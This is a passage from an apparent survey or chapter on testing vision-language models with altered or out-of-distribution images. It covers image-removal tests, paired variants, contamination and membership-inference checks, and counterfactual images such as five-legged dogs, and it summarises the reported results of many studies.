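Removing the picture is the easiest of these tests to run, but its results are easy to over-interpret. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six visual benchmarks with the images left out. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy, and they often described pictures they had not been given.

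Part of that 70–80% may be luck. A model that normally scores 70% on yes/no questions would still score about 50% by guessing at random, which is 71% of its normal accuracy. But luck can't explain all of it. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat both the leading multimodal models and the average radiologist, so it must have worked out many of the answers from the wording of the questions.

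*DatBench* (2026) lists three reasons a model can answer without looking at the image. It may already know the fact (a mosquito has four life stages), the usual answer may be right (toilets are mostly white), or the question may contain everything needed to work out the answer. The format can also leak the answer. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice volume question whose layout never changed.

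These results are strong evidence against the benchmarks but weaker evidence against the models. A model that guesses "white" when asked the colour of a toilet it can't see may still use the image when it has one. To find out whether it does, the evaluator has to show it a toilet for which that guess is wrong, such as a green one.

The wording of a removal test also affects the score. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. An evaluator who screens questions by asking a model to guess will therefore miss some that the model can answer without the image.

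### Why each variant needs a partner

Suppose a model answers "1.2" to every bar chart. It gets charts A and B right, so an evaluator who used only that pair would conclude that a shortened axis doesn't mislead it. But it gets chart C wrong, because the right answer there is 2. A model that ignores its input passes every same-answer variant if the test checks only whether the answer stayed the same.

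Checking against the correct answer doesn't fully solve the problem. Mahbub and colleagues score each pair by subtracting the error on the honest chart from the error on the misleading one. If a model always gives option *c* and the correct option is *g*, its score is

|*c* − *g*| − |*c* − *g*| = 0,

which is also the score of a perfect reader. Something like this seems to have happened with Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model in its family. It scored exactly 0 on shortened axes, while the 4B and 8B versions scored 0.63 and 0.66. Mahbub and colleagues also give no result for their test of whether its answers shifted, as one would expect if it gave the same answer to both charts in every pair. The smallest model therefore looks the most robust, probably because it wasn't responding to the change at all. It wasn't blind to charts in general, since an upside-down axis moved its answers by 2.57 points.

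Changed-answer variants have the opposite weakness. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommended that test builders also make small edits to their items that change the correct answer. They did this for ten datasets, mostly of text, and accuracy was up to 25% lower on the edited items. One item pairs two photographs with a true sentence saying that one of them shows two chow dogs of similar colour and pose facing each other. The sentence becomes false if you change "chow dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three", or swap one photograph for a similar one.

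Every edited version of that item is false, so a model could get them all right by answering "false" whenever something looked altered. Including a harmless edit, such as slightly darkening the photograph, would expose this. Models do react to harmless edits. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports substantial instability after edits as small as shifting a picture by a few pixels, and *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that laying text over an image changed 19.2% of answers.

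A good test uses variants that keep the answer and variants that change it on the same item, and gives credit only if the model gets the whole group right. The clocks that Hu and colleagues generated include both kinds, so they can be used this way. Using only same-answer variants would probably make most models look better than they are, because *PARC* (2025) found that VLMs handle rephrasings better than changes of meaning, in both text and images.

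Even a model that passes both may be using a shortcut the evaluator didn't think of. Gardner and colleagues say their edited items can show that a model lacks an ability but can't confirm that it has one.

### New combinations and longer tasks

Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *On the generalization capacity of neural networks during generic multimodal reasoning*, divided out-of-distribution tests into three groups: more distractors, new combinations of familiar parts, and more complex tasks than in training. They trained small networks from scratch, so they knew exactly what each one's training data contained. The networks received symbols for coloured letters on a 10 × 10 grid, with an instruction such as "say whether there is a red b". Eight instructions, 26 letters and 10 colours give 2,080 basic tasks, which the researchers could join with "if, then, else".

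- **Distractors.** The networks trained on grids with one to five irrelevant letters and faced up to 40 in the test. Two transformers (the design behind most current language models) did very well. Both had cross-attention, a component that lets one input, such as the instruction, select information from another. Transformers without it got much worse between 10 and 20 distractors.
- **New combinations.** A network might learn to locate a red b and to say whether a blue a was present, and then have to say whether a red b was present. Every network scored above 78%, against 33% for chance, and the two with cross-attention scored above 97%.
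- **More complex tasks.** After training on single tasks and on tasks with one "if", every network scored at or below chance on tasks with more of them. Adding layers helped with distractors and new combinations but not with this.

The researchers also tested new combinations of tasks within a single "if" statement. The best network got over 98% of its training examples right, but scored only 75.4% on fresh examples of combinations it had trained on and 65.7% on new combinations. Most of the shortfall on new combinations therefore had nothing to do with their being new. Without the 75.4% score for comparison, the whole shortfall could be mistaken for a failure to combine tasks.

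Ito and colleagues suggested that transformers may have no mechanism for handling structures more complex than those in their training data. Their networks were tiny by current standards and had to answer in one pass, whereas a current VLM can write out intermediate steps. Their result is no longer a guide to what transformers can do, but dividing tests by kind is still useful because a model can pass one kind and fail another.

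More recent work has tested new combinations in VLMs directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning on two separate skills: adding up the areas of labelled shapes, and finding the shape nearest to a target on a grid. They then asked for the total area of the target and its nearest neighbour. The model scored 74.6% on areas and 83.2% on nearest shapes. If the combined question simply needed both skills to work, we would expect about

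0.746 × 0.832 ≈ 62%.

The model scored 31.2% on the combined questions when it worked from pictures. When Li and colleagues instead trained and tested it on written descriptions of the shapes, it scored 81.2%, so it could combine the procedures but had more trouble doing so from a picture. This may be partly because the combined pictures could be nearly twice as wide as the training pictures. Accuracy with pictures rose to 52.8% when the researchers had the model describe the picture first and rewarded correct intermediate steps.

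A newer task isn't always harder. Li and colleagues also asked for the area of the target or of the shape farthest from it, whichever was larger. They expected this to be more challenging, but the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored 40.4%, better than on the original combination. This may be because a mistake about the smaller shape often doesn't affect the answer.

Other studies report similar weaknesses. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025), all the models had trouble combining spatial relations with objects. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) reports that robot models often do well on the combinations of object and target that people have demonstrated and much worse on the rest. The training data may be part of the cause, since large datasets contain only a small share of the possible combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead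 to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) argues that this pushes models towards memorising the common ones.

But combined items are often also harder because they contain more things. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs to count triangles, circles and squares in pictures with one, two or three kinds of shape. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 58% with one kind, 54% with two and 30% with three. They conclude that models count one kind of shape reliably and fail when kinds are combined. But 58% is hardly reliable, and Gemma 3 27B managed only 26%. The pictures also had up to 20 shapes *of each kind*, so the average total rose from about 10 with one kind to about 31 with three. The drop may come from crowding, and a fairer test would keep the total fixed.

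*Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) separates the two losses in accuracy. The researchers gave models a picture, a true caption, for instance about a dark brown sofa in a living room, and false captions that each had one detail wrong. A model succeeded if it preferred the true caption to all the false ones. The researchers then tested the same details one at a time in short captions, and counted a success only if the model got every one right. The difference between the two success rates is the accuracy lost when a model has to handle the details together.

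For captions with objects, attributes and relations, six of the seven models did 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points worse when the details were combined. The seventh, which had special training for such captions, did better when they were combined. Each extra attribute made models 2.6 to 4.1 points worse at spotting a wrong attribute, so four extra attributes would lower their scores by 10 to 16 points. In these tests, adding details to check hurt performance more than combining them did. However, the models only ranked captions, and models that write their own answers may behave differently.

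### How strong to make the change

Changing several things at once is closer to real use, but only changing them one at a time shows which one caused a drop in accuracy. Hu and colleagues tested their clocks both ways. Their trained model read 37.4% of the times exactly under mild variation, 28.7% with a new camera angle, 26.6% with new lighting and 20.0% with both. The separate losses of 8.7 and 10.8 points add up to 19.5, close to the combined loss of 17.4, so angle and lighting seem to cause mostly separate errors.

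Combining changes doesn't always lower a model's score more than making one change. Molmo2-8B's score fell from 20.1% to 14.6% with a new angle, but only to 16.1% when the lighting changed as well. That 1.5-point difference may be noise.

Changing a task in steps shows where a model starts to fail. In the bar chart with values of 50 and 60, an evaluator could start the axis at 0, 20, 40 and then 45. A model that reads the axis should give the ratio of the values as 1.2 every time, while one that compares heights should answer 1.2, 1.33, 2 and 3. It would be hard to explain answers that rise like this unless the model was comparing heights. To test new combinations, an evaluator can use *COGITAO*, which generates grid puzzles and lets the evaluator choose how many of 28 transformations to chain together.

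Results on longer chains need careful interpretation, because accuracy falls with length even if the model uses the right procedure throughout. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake makes the answer wrong, it will complete about 60% of ten-step tasks and 36% of twenty-step tasks. We would expect an imperfect skill to produce a steady decline along that curve, while a sudden collapse just past the length of the longest training example suggests that the model never learned the general rule.

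Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, looked for such a collapse in image generators that they trained from scratch. They trained one generator to draw circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels, then asked it for smaller and larger ones. It succeeded 51.5% of the time overall, but its success depended on the size. In all three training runs, it mostly succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and mostly failed from 27.

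Sethi and colleagues also worked out what a memorised pattern would produce: the nearest size from training, so a radius of 20 for any larger request. To count as correct, a drawn circle had to overlap the right one by at least 90% (the area they share, divided by the area they cover between them). For two circles with the same centre, a radius of 20 and a requested radius of *r*, the overlap is (20/*r*)². That comes to

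- 91% at *r* = 21, which passes
- 83% at *r* = 22, which fails
- 69% at *r* = 24, which fails clearly.

A request for 21 pixels therefore can't show whether the generator learned the skill or memorised the pattern, because the change is smaller than the test's tolerance. Success at 24 does show that the generator drew larger circles than any in its training data. It had learned something about size, but this worked only up to about four pixels beyond its training range.

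Whether a generator learned rotation depended on the random seed. Sethi and colleagues trained the same generator ten times on arrows at angles from 45° to 315°, changing only the seed, and then had each one draw arrows at the missing angles. The average error was below 2° for four of the ten, 8° to 15° for three, and more than 30° for the other three. All ten drew the training angles correctly, so only the test on missing angles showed which had learned to rotate an arrow all the way round.

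## Checking that the variants are new to the model

Sethi and colleagues knew that a circle with a radius of 24 pixels was new to their generator, because they had trained it themselves and used no radius above 20. Few evaluators can be this sure, because whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the training data, and the developers of most leading models don't publish theirs.

How odd an image looks to people is a poor guide to how rare it is in a model's training data. Bent clock dials look very strange, but the web probably has many pictures of Dalí's famous melting watches. Thin clock hands with arrowheads look ordinary but may be much rarer. GPT-4.1 did better on the bent dials than on the thin hands, which would make sense if its training data contained more bent dials, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

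### Searching open training data

When the training data are public, researchers can search them for the variants. Much of this work uses CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and supplies the image features for many VLMs. Open versions of CLIP are trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web.

One method looks for each test image's nearest neighbour in the training data. It compares the features that a model such as CLIP computes for each image. Their cosine similarity is close to 1 when two images are much alike. For a test image *t*,

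similarity(*t*) = the largest value of cos(*t*, *x*) over all training images *x*.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for near duplicates of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, which researchers had long treated as out-of-distribution. The drawings are out-of-distribution for models trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. But 3.1% of them had near duplicates in LAION-400M, CLIP's training data, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. CLIP also did better on drawings that were more similar to a training image, classifying 35% correctly where the nearest image had a similarity of 0.38 and up to 69% where the similarity was near 1.

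Drawings of common objects may have closer neighbours and also be easier to recognise, so this correlation doesn't show that the neighbours helped. The researchers therefore retrained CLIP without the close neighbours. They started from about 200 million images, including ImageNet, and deleted every image that was closer to a test drawing than anything in ImageNet was. This removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on the drawings from 50.2% to 44.8%. If close neighbours explained CLIP's success, the researchers would have expected accuracy to fall to about 14%, judging by models trained on ImageNet alone. The neighbours evidently explained only a small part of it.

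However, the deletion left plenty of other drawings in the training data. A sketch of a cat could stay if the test contained only sketches of dogs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, went back to this problem, which they call domain contamination. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural images or renditions (sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures), and trained classifiers to sort the rest. A training set that the earlier study had pruned against six tests at once still contained at least 6.4% renditions, which is over 11 million images. They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images each and tested it on cleaned test sets:

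| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When the model was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them fell by more than half. It was still far above chance, so the model had learned something about drawings from photographs, but much less than its earlier scores suggested.

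The two results are compatible. CLIP needed drawings in its training data, but they didn't have to be close to the test drawings. This can also be a problem for an evaluator who makes a variant, because a new picture of a five-legged dog may have no near copy in the training data and still belong to a familiar kind, such as cartoon animals with odd bodies.

Similarity scores can also raise false alarms. A close match in the training data is only a problem for the test if it has the same correct answer as the variant. If an evaluator adds a fifth leg to an animal in a well-known photograph, the edited picture will probably closely match the original. But the original shows four legs, so a model that answers from memory will get the variant wrong.

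### Counting concepts and pairs

Looking for similar images is slow, and its results depend on the model that measures similarity. A faster method is to count how often the subject of a test item occurs in the training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) did this for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, in five public datasets. They counted a training example only if the concept's name was in the caption and an image-tagging model also found the concept in the picture. Checking both was necessary because in 5% to 36% of the examples, depending on the dataset, the caption and picture had no concept in common.

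They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators. For CLIP, the relationship was roughly

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(number of examples),

so each tenfold increase in examples brought about the same gain. If going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 adds five points (an invented figure), the next five points take 90,000 more. The trend held when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and also for models trained entirely on synthetic images.

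They then collected 130,000 test images of 290 concepts that were rare in all the datasets, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these images than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Rarity may not fully explain the lower scores, because some of these concepts are also hard to recognise. People also struggle to tell a wormsnake from other small brown snakes, and counting training examples doesn't show whether a model failed because a concept was rare or because it was difficult.

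Captions also leave out details that people don't think worth mentioning. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that "yellow banana" is a less likely phrase than "green banana", because everyone expects bananas to be yellow. An evaluator who counted phrases would mistake green bananas for the usual case and yellow ones for the variant. The paper also estimates that only about 0.2% of the data is relevant to temporal reasoning, whereas the word "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions.

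Many variants combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way, and for these the evaluator needs to count pairs. A raw count isn't enough, since a pair of rare words will be rare even if the words always go together. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a* and *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

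If two words each occur in 1% of captions, they would appear together by chance in 0.01% of captions. If they actually appear together in 0.1%, the ratio of observed to expected frequency is 10 and the PMI is positive. A ratio below 1 gives a negative PMI, meaning the words appear together less often than expected by chance.

In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) generated 200,000 images of an object next to something else, choosing pairs from across the whole range of PMI in LAION-400M. CLIP's accuracy in naming the object had a correlation of 0.97 with PMI, and was 14 points lower for the least associated 5% of pairs than for the most associated 5%. Larger versions of CLIP reduced the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Accuracy fell in a similar way when a small picture of an unrelated object was pasted into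 an ordinary photograph. LLaVA, a VLM built on CLIP, showed the same pattern, and also tended to answer "yes" to questions about things that often occur together, whatever the picture showed.

A model can still do well on rare pairs. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* reports that the frequencies of individual objects predict CLIP's accuracy on combinations that never occur together in training. However, in experiments with controlled training data, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that CLIP could do worse on new objects in a style it had partly seen than on a style it had never seen.

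A model can score higher on familiar verb-noun pairs without understanding them better. Guo and Wray (*Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, 2026) studied a model that matches kitchen videos with short descriptions such as "cut onion". They counted the verbs, nouns and pairs in its public training data, then sorted 9,668 test items into 8,648 with familiar pairs, 713 with new pairs of familiar words, and 307 with a new word. The model matched videos better when the pair was more common in training, even after they controlled for the frequency of each word.

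They then changed one word at a time. Greater exposure to a pair was associated with a stronger preference for "cut onion" over "cut tomato", but a slightly weaker preference for "cut onion" over "wash onion". The benchmark's scoring partly hides this difference because it averages verb overlap and noun overlap. For a video of someone cutting an onion, "wash onion" scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

### Comparing original and altered items

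These counts aren't available for closed models, so evaluators use substitutes. Public web datasets work reasonably well. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept frequencies of different datasets, and models trained on private data also did badly on concepts that are rare in the public ones. Other substitutes are weaker. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* relates accuracy on emotions to how often their names occur in Google Books. Accuracy is poor for emotions with rare names, such as contempt, but contempt may also be harder to see in a face than joy.

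Counts of this kind say nothing about whether a particular test leaked into the training data. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in training data, is a separate worry, and one way to look for it is to compare a model's accuracy on the original items with its accuracy on altered ones. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, do this as follows:

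1. Take a multiple-choice question about an image and pick one of the wrong options at random as the new correct answer. In their example, a speed limit of 35 becomes 45.
2. Have GPT-4o write a detailed description of an image for which the new answer would be right, given the question and both answers.
3. Have an image generator draw that description while following the outlines of the original, so that the layout stays the same.
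4. Discard any image that doesn't clearly support the new answer.
5. Test the model on both versions, and flag it as contaminated if its accuracy is lower on the altered one.

A model that can read road signs should read both the original and the altered sign correctly, while one that has memorised "35" should fail on the altered sign. The test only works if the altered items are no harder than the originals.

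Park and colleagues tested the method by training two open models on the benchmark MMStar itself. They fine-tuned each model in two ways, for one, two or three passes over the data, which gave six contaminated versions of each model.

| Model | Original items | Altered items | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, contaminated | 41.8–54.3% | 33.3–44.2% | −8.3 to −16.2 |
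| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, contaminated | 78.4–99.0% | 55.0–71.3% | −7.1 to −43.0 |

Park and colleagues' method flagged all twelve contaminated versions and neither clean model. An older method checks whether a model has improved at answering without the picture. It missed one of the six LLaVA versions and needs a clean model for comparison. Park and colleagues' method also worked when the models had trained on reworded versions of the questions, and when it used pairs of real photographs instead of generated ones.

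The contamination in these cases was strong because the researchers set the learning rate to inflate the scores. A more realistic leak was much harder to detect. They mixed another benchmark, RealWorldQA, into 665,000 ordinary training examples and trained LLaVA on the mixture once. Its accuracy fell from 51.8% on the original items to 50.0% on the altered ones, a large enough drop for the model to be flagged. But with 440 images, that is a drop from 228 correct answers to 220, which could easily be luck. The leak hadn't raised the score on the original items either, since the clean model got 229 of them right.

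The rule in step 5 can also miss contaminated models when the altered items are much easier. Clean LLaVA gained 31.5 points on the altered MMStar images, so a contaminated model could lose 30 of those points and still pass. If the altered items were harder, the rule would flag clean models. This happened in an early version, where GPT-4o wasn't given the original answer and the generated pictures often left out something important. The method doesn't need a clean copy of the model under test, but it does need evidence from other models or people that the altered items are no harder.

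A model can score lower on the altered items even if it never trained on the test, so a lower score alone doesn't show contamination. If the model gives the usual answer whatever the picture shows, it will do worse when the new answer is unusual.

### Guessing whether an item was in the training data

Membership inference tries to determine whether each item was in the model's training data. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on, so a method computes a score from these probabilities and guesses that high-scoring items were in the training data. Researchers judge a method by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random training item a higher score than a random outside item. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

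To measure how well a method detects training images, researchers also need outside images that the model can't have trained on. The easiest way to get them is to collect images after the model's release, but newer photographs differ from older ones in ways unrelated to training. Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, examined a common test set of this kind and could tell its training images from its outside images with an AUROC of 0.949 without using the model under test. They then built a test using a model whose training data are fully public and 6,000 images, with the training and outside images matched by source and date. The best existing methods scored close to chance on it.

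*FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2026) reports even higher figures using simple features such as texture statistics. Its classifier reached 0.991 without querying the model, while the best published attack on the same photographs, which did query it, had reached 0.942. That attack may have detected membership, but its score is not evidence that it did.

*Lost in Modality* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2026) shows how much the choice of outside items affects the results. Tong and colleagues ran six methods on four open models, using questions from ScienceQA, whose training set was in the models' training data. When the outside items came from the ScienceQA test set, every AUROC fell between 0.47 and 0.53. When they were diagrams from another dataset, AUROCs ranged from 0.29 to 0.72, so some methods systematically misclassified outside items as training items. Tong and colleagues acknowledge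 that the ScienceQA test questions may also have leaked into the training data, which could also explain the near-chance results because there would be no difference to find.

The same confusion makes membership inference a poor check on variants. An edited or generated image differs from its original by design, so a method that separates variants from originals may only be detecting the editing or generation.

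Detection can be more accurate when the leak is recent and concentrated. Emelyanov and colleagues trained a detector on how a model responded to slightly reworded questions, using random splits so that the seen and unseen questions were alike. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the model it was built for, and between 0.66 and 0.90 on five others. But it looked for data that the models had been deliberately fine-tuned on, and it needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide in full.

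### Choosing images by how badly other models score

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) redefine "out-of-distribution" (OOD) so that they don't need to know what was in the training data. They count an object as OOD if it has little to do with the main subject of the picture or appears in an unusual form. They reason that training on captions puts little emphasis on such objects.

Lin and colleagues took labelled images from four public datasets of everyday scenes and street traffic, and had two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, score how well each object's name fitted its picture. An object became a candidate if its score fell below 0.05 or if the name of something else scored higher. They called a candidate hard if both models flagged it and simple if only one did. People then checked samples. The final benchmark has about 40,000 yes/no items, which ask whether the picture contains the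 object and whether it does *not* contain it.

| Model | Ordinary items | Simple OOD | Hard OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |

All ten models tested lost between 21 and 34 points on the hard items, where guessing would score 50%. These are older models, so the figures don't show how well the best current ones would do.

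It is less clear that the images are out-of-distribution in the usual sense. The objects are of common kinds, and Lin and colleagues selected them because two models had trouble with them. Small, half-hidden or badly lit objects would pass that filter even if the training data contained many of them. For open models, Lin and colleagues support the out-of-distribution label by estimating how much a comparable set overlaps with the training data, and they find very little overlap. For closed models, they infer the label from the drop in accuracy, so the drop can't also be evidence that these models fail *because* the images are new to them.

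The published rates also suggest that some of the difficulty comes from the wording of the questions. When Lin and colleagues told Gemini to work step by step, its accuracy on hard items rose from 63.5% to 73.5%. Its precision and recall imply that it answered about 65% of the positive questions correctly with or without the instruction, while its accuracy on the negated ones rose from 61% to 82%. The instruction apparently helped it handle the word "not", but didn't help it find more objects. OODBench is a useful collection of objects that models overlook, but it provides weaker evidence about memorisation than a test that starts from a named pattern.

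### Safeguards and their limits

Since evaluators usually can't prove that an item is new, they try to make it very likely.

A program that draws clocks or charts with random settings can produce more images than any training set could hold, each with an exact answer. The individual images will almost certainly be new to the model, but the drawing style may not be. GPT-4.1, for example, had probably been trained on clocks in the same style as Fu and colleagues' plain ones. Once the program is public, developers can also use it to generate as much training data as they like.

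**Keeping the test private**, as ClockBench does, prevents direct copying, but outsiders can't check the items for errors or judge how ordinary they are. The protection is also incomplete, because testing a model hosted by its developer means sending the developer the images.

**Using items made after the model's release.** A model can't have trained on a photograph taken after its release, unless the developer has updated it since. But the results on membership inference show how much new photographs can differ from old ones, and a drop in accuracy may come from that difference. Testers can control for this by collecting new ordinary items at the same time and in the same way as the new variants. For example, if a model reads ordinary clocks well in new photographs but reads altered clocks badly in photographs taken the same month, the date of the photographs can't explain the gap.

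All three safeguards protect against the model having seen copies of the test items in training. They do much less to protect against its familiarity with that kind of item, which mattered for CLIP and drawings.

### How published variants age

A variant is most informative before it is published. After that, developers can train on it or on thousands of similar items, and they may do so without intending to cheat, since a published weakness is an obvious thing to fix. If a later model passes, it may have learned the skill, its training may have covered that variant, or both.

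Qu and Xie deliberately produced a small example of this. CLIP had been 10 points less accurate on photographs with an unrelated object pasted in than on those with a related one. After they fine-tuned it on pictures edited this way, the gap shrank to 1 point on new pictures of the same type. But on the fully generated images, accuracy depended on co-occurrence about as much as it did after fine-tuning on unedited photographs. An evaluator who tested only pasted pictures would have wrongly concluded that the model could now handle unusual combinations in general.

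The second set of images showed the difference, and evaluators can plan for such a set when they design a test. They can build two families of variants that make the same shortcut fail in different ways, then publish one and hold back the other. For clocks, the published family might have thin hands with arrowheads, and the unpublished one a thick minute hand and a thin hour hand. A model that tells the hands apart by length should do well on both.

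Suppose a model scores 30% on each family at the start, and its successor a year later scores 80% on the published one and 45% on the other (the numbers are invented). Then, roughly,

- gain from a better skill = 45 − 30 = 15 points
- gain from covering the published variant = (80 − 30) − 15 = 35 points.

The calculation assumes that greater skill would raise both scores equally, which is more plausible if the two families were about equally hard for several models at the start. The evaluator has to run both families on the older model before publication, because the developer may have withdrawn that model by the time a successor appears.

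If the second family of variants resembles the published one too closely, training on one will also prepare the model for the other, and the model will appear to have learned the skill even if it hasn't. If the second family is too different, a model that has learned the skill the published variants were meant to test may still fail because the new variants require something extra. Reversing the thickness of the hands is a fair choice because it adds no new step to reading the clock, but a 24-hour dial would be unfair because it changes the rule for reading the hour.

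The unpublished family also becomes less reliable, though more slowly, because each test of a hosted model gives the developer another chance to see it. An evaluator who wants to track progress over several years will eventually need to publish it and have a third family ready.

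## Images that contradict what the model knows

A picture of a five-legged dog is a useful test because a model that counts the legs will answer five, while one that relies on recall will answer four. Researchers call a picture edited to contradict a well-known fact a counterfactual image. The canonical answer is the one that is usually true of the subject, in this case four.

Evaluators build the test in four steps:

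1. Show the model an ordinary picture of the subject and check that it knows the usual number. A model that doesn't know the Adidas logo has three stripes has no reason to answer "three" when it sees four.
2. Change one countable feature and leave everything else alone, for example by adding a fourth stripe.
3. Ask a neutral question, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" If the question mentions four legs, the wording itself may cause the mistake.
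4. Sort the answers into correct, canonical and other.

The bias rate is the share of *all* answers to counterfactual images that are canonical, which differs from the share of *errors* that are canonical. A model that gets 90% of the images right and gives the canonical answer to the rest has a bias rate of only 10%, although all its errors are canonical.

### Extra legs and extra stripes

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) uses this design in a test called VLMBias, which has 464 different pictures, each at three sizes, covering seven subjects. The paper reports results for five leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the ordinary pictures correctly. On the main test, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers were canonical.

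| Subject | What changed | Correct | Canonical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | A stripe, circle or similar feature | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | The true answer reversed | 24% | 76% |
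| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |

The row for illusions covers only the altered ones. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them, and the altered version makes them actually unequal. The published average also includes the original illusions, for which the canonical answer is right. Models got 78% of the originals and 24% of the altered versions right, so their combined score looks like guessing. With only the altered illusions, the average over the seven subjects would be 13.2% correct and 79.6% canonical. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception because it did better on the altered illusions (66%) than on the originals (43%), so it can't have been repeating textbook answers.

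The perfect score on ordinary pictures is weaker evidence than it sounds. Vo and colleagues checked only 66 of them, about eleven for each of six subjects. A model that miscounts one picture in ten would still get eleven out of eleven right about 31% of the time. More importantly, a model can get a perfect score on these pictures by recall, without counting.

Models evidently fill in what they expect from the rest of a picture, as well as falling back on memorised facts. Vo and colleagues generated grids in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell rises steadily towards the centre, then changed a single cell. No model can have memorised these grids, but 43% of the answers gave the number that would have fitted the surrounding pattern.

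The researchers then removed the surroundings that made each subject recognisable. They isolated logos and other features from their photographs, and redrew the abstract pictures so that they no longer resembled the originals. Accuracy rose by 21 points to 38% and the bias rate fell by 41 points to 35%, so other wrong answers rose from 7% to 27%. The gain in accuracy was only about half the fall in the bias rate, which suggests that these models often couldn't count the features even when they didn't give the familiar answer.

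### Counting small numbers

Some VLMBias pictures are hard to count even for a model with no expectations, such as a Go board with 18 or 20 lines instead of 19. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses mostly small numbers. Its dataset, first published in May 2026 and later revised, has 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, including a rabbit with four ears and a car with six wheels. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off.

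The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. However, each human answer was the majority vote of about 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures (96.9%) but only 47.5% on the altered ones, below the open model Gemma-4-31B (64.6%).

On the altered pictures, 39.1% of all answers were canonical and 11.4% were other errors. The share of errors that were canonical is therefore

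39.1 / (39.1 + 11.4) ≈ 77%.

Each question had four options: the correct number, the canonical number and two others. A model that guessed at random when it couldn't count would choose the canonical number in only a third of its errors. The options didn't create the bias toward the canonical number, because about 74% of errors were still canonical when models had to complete a sentence with their own number.

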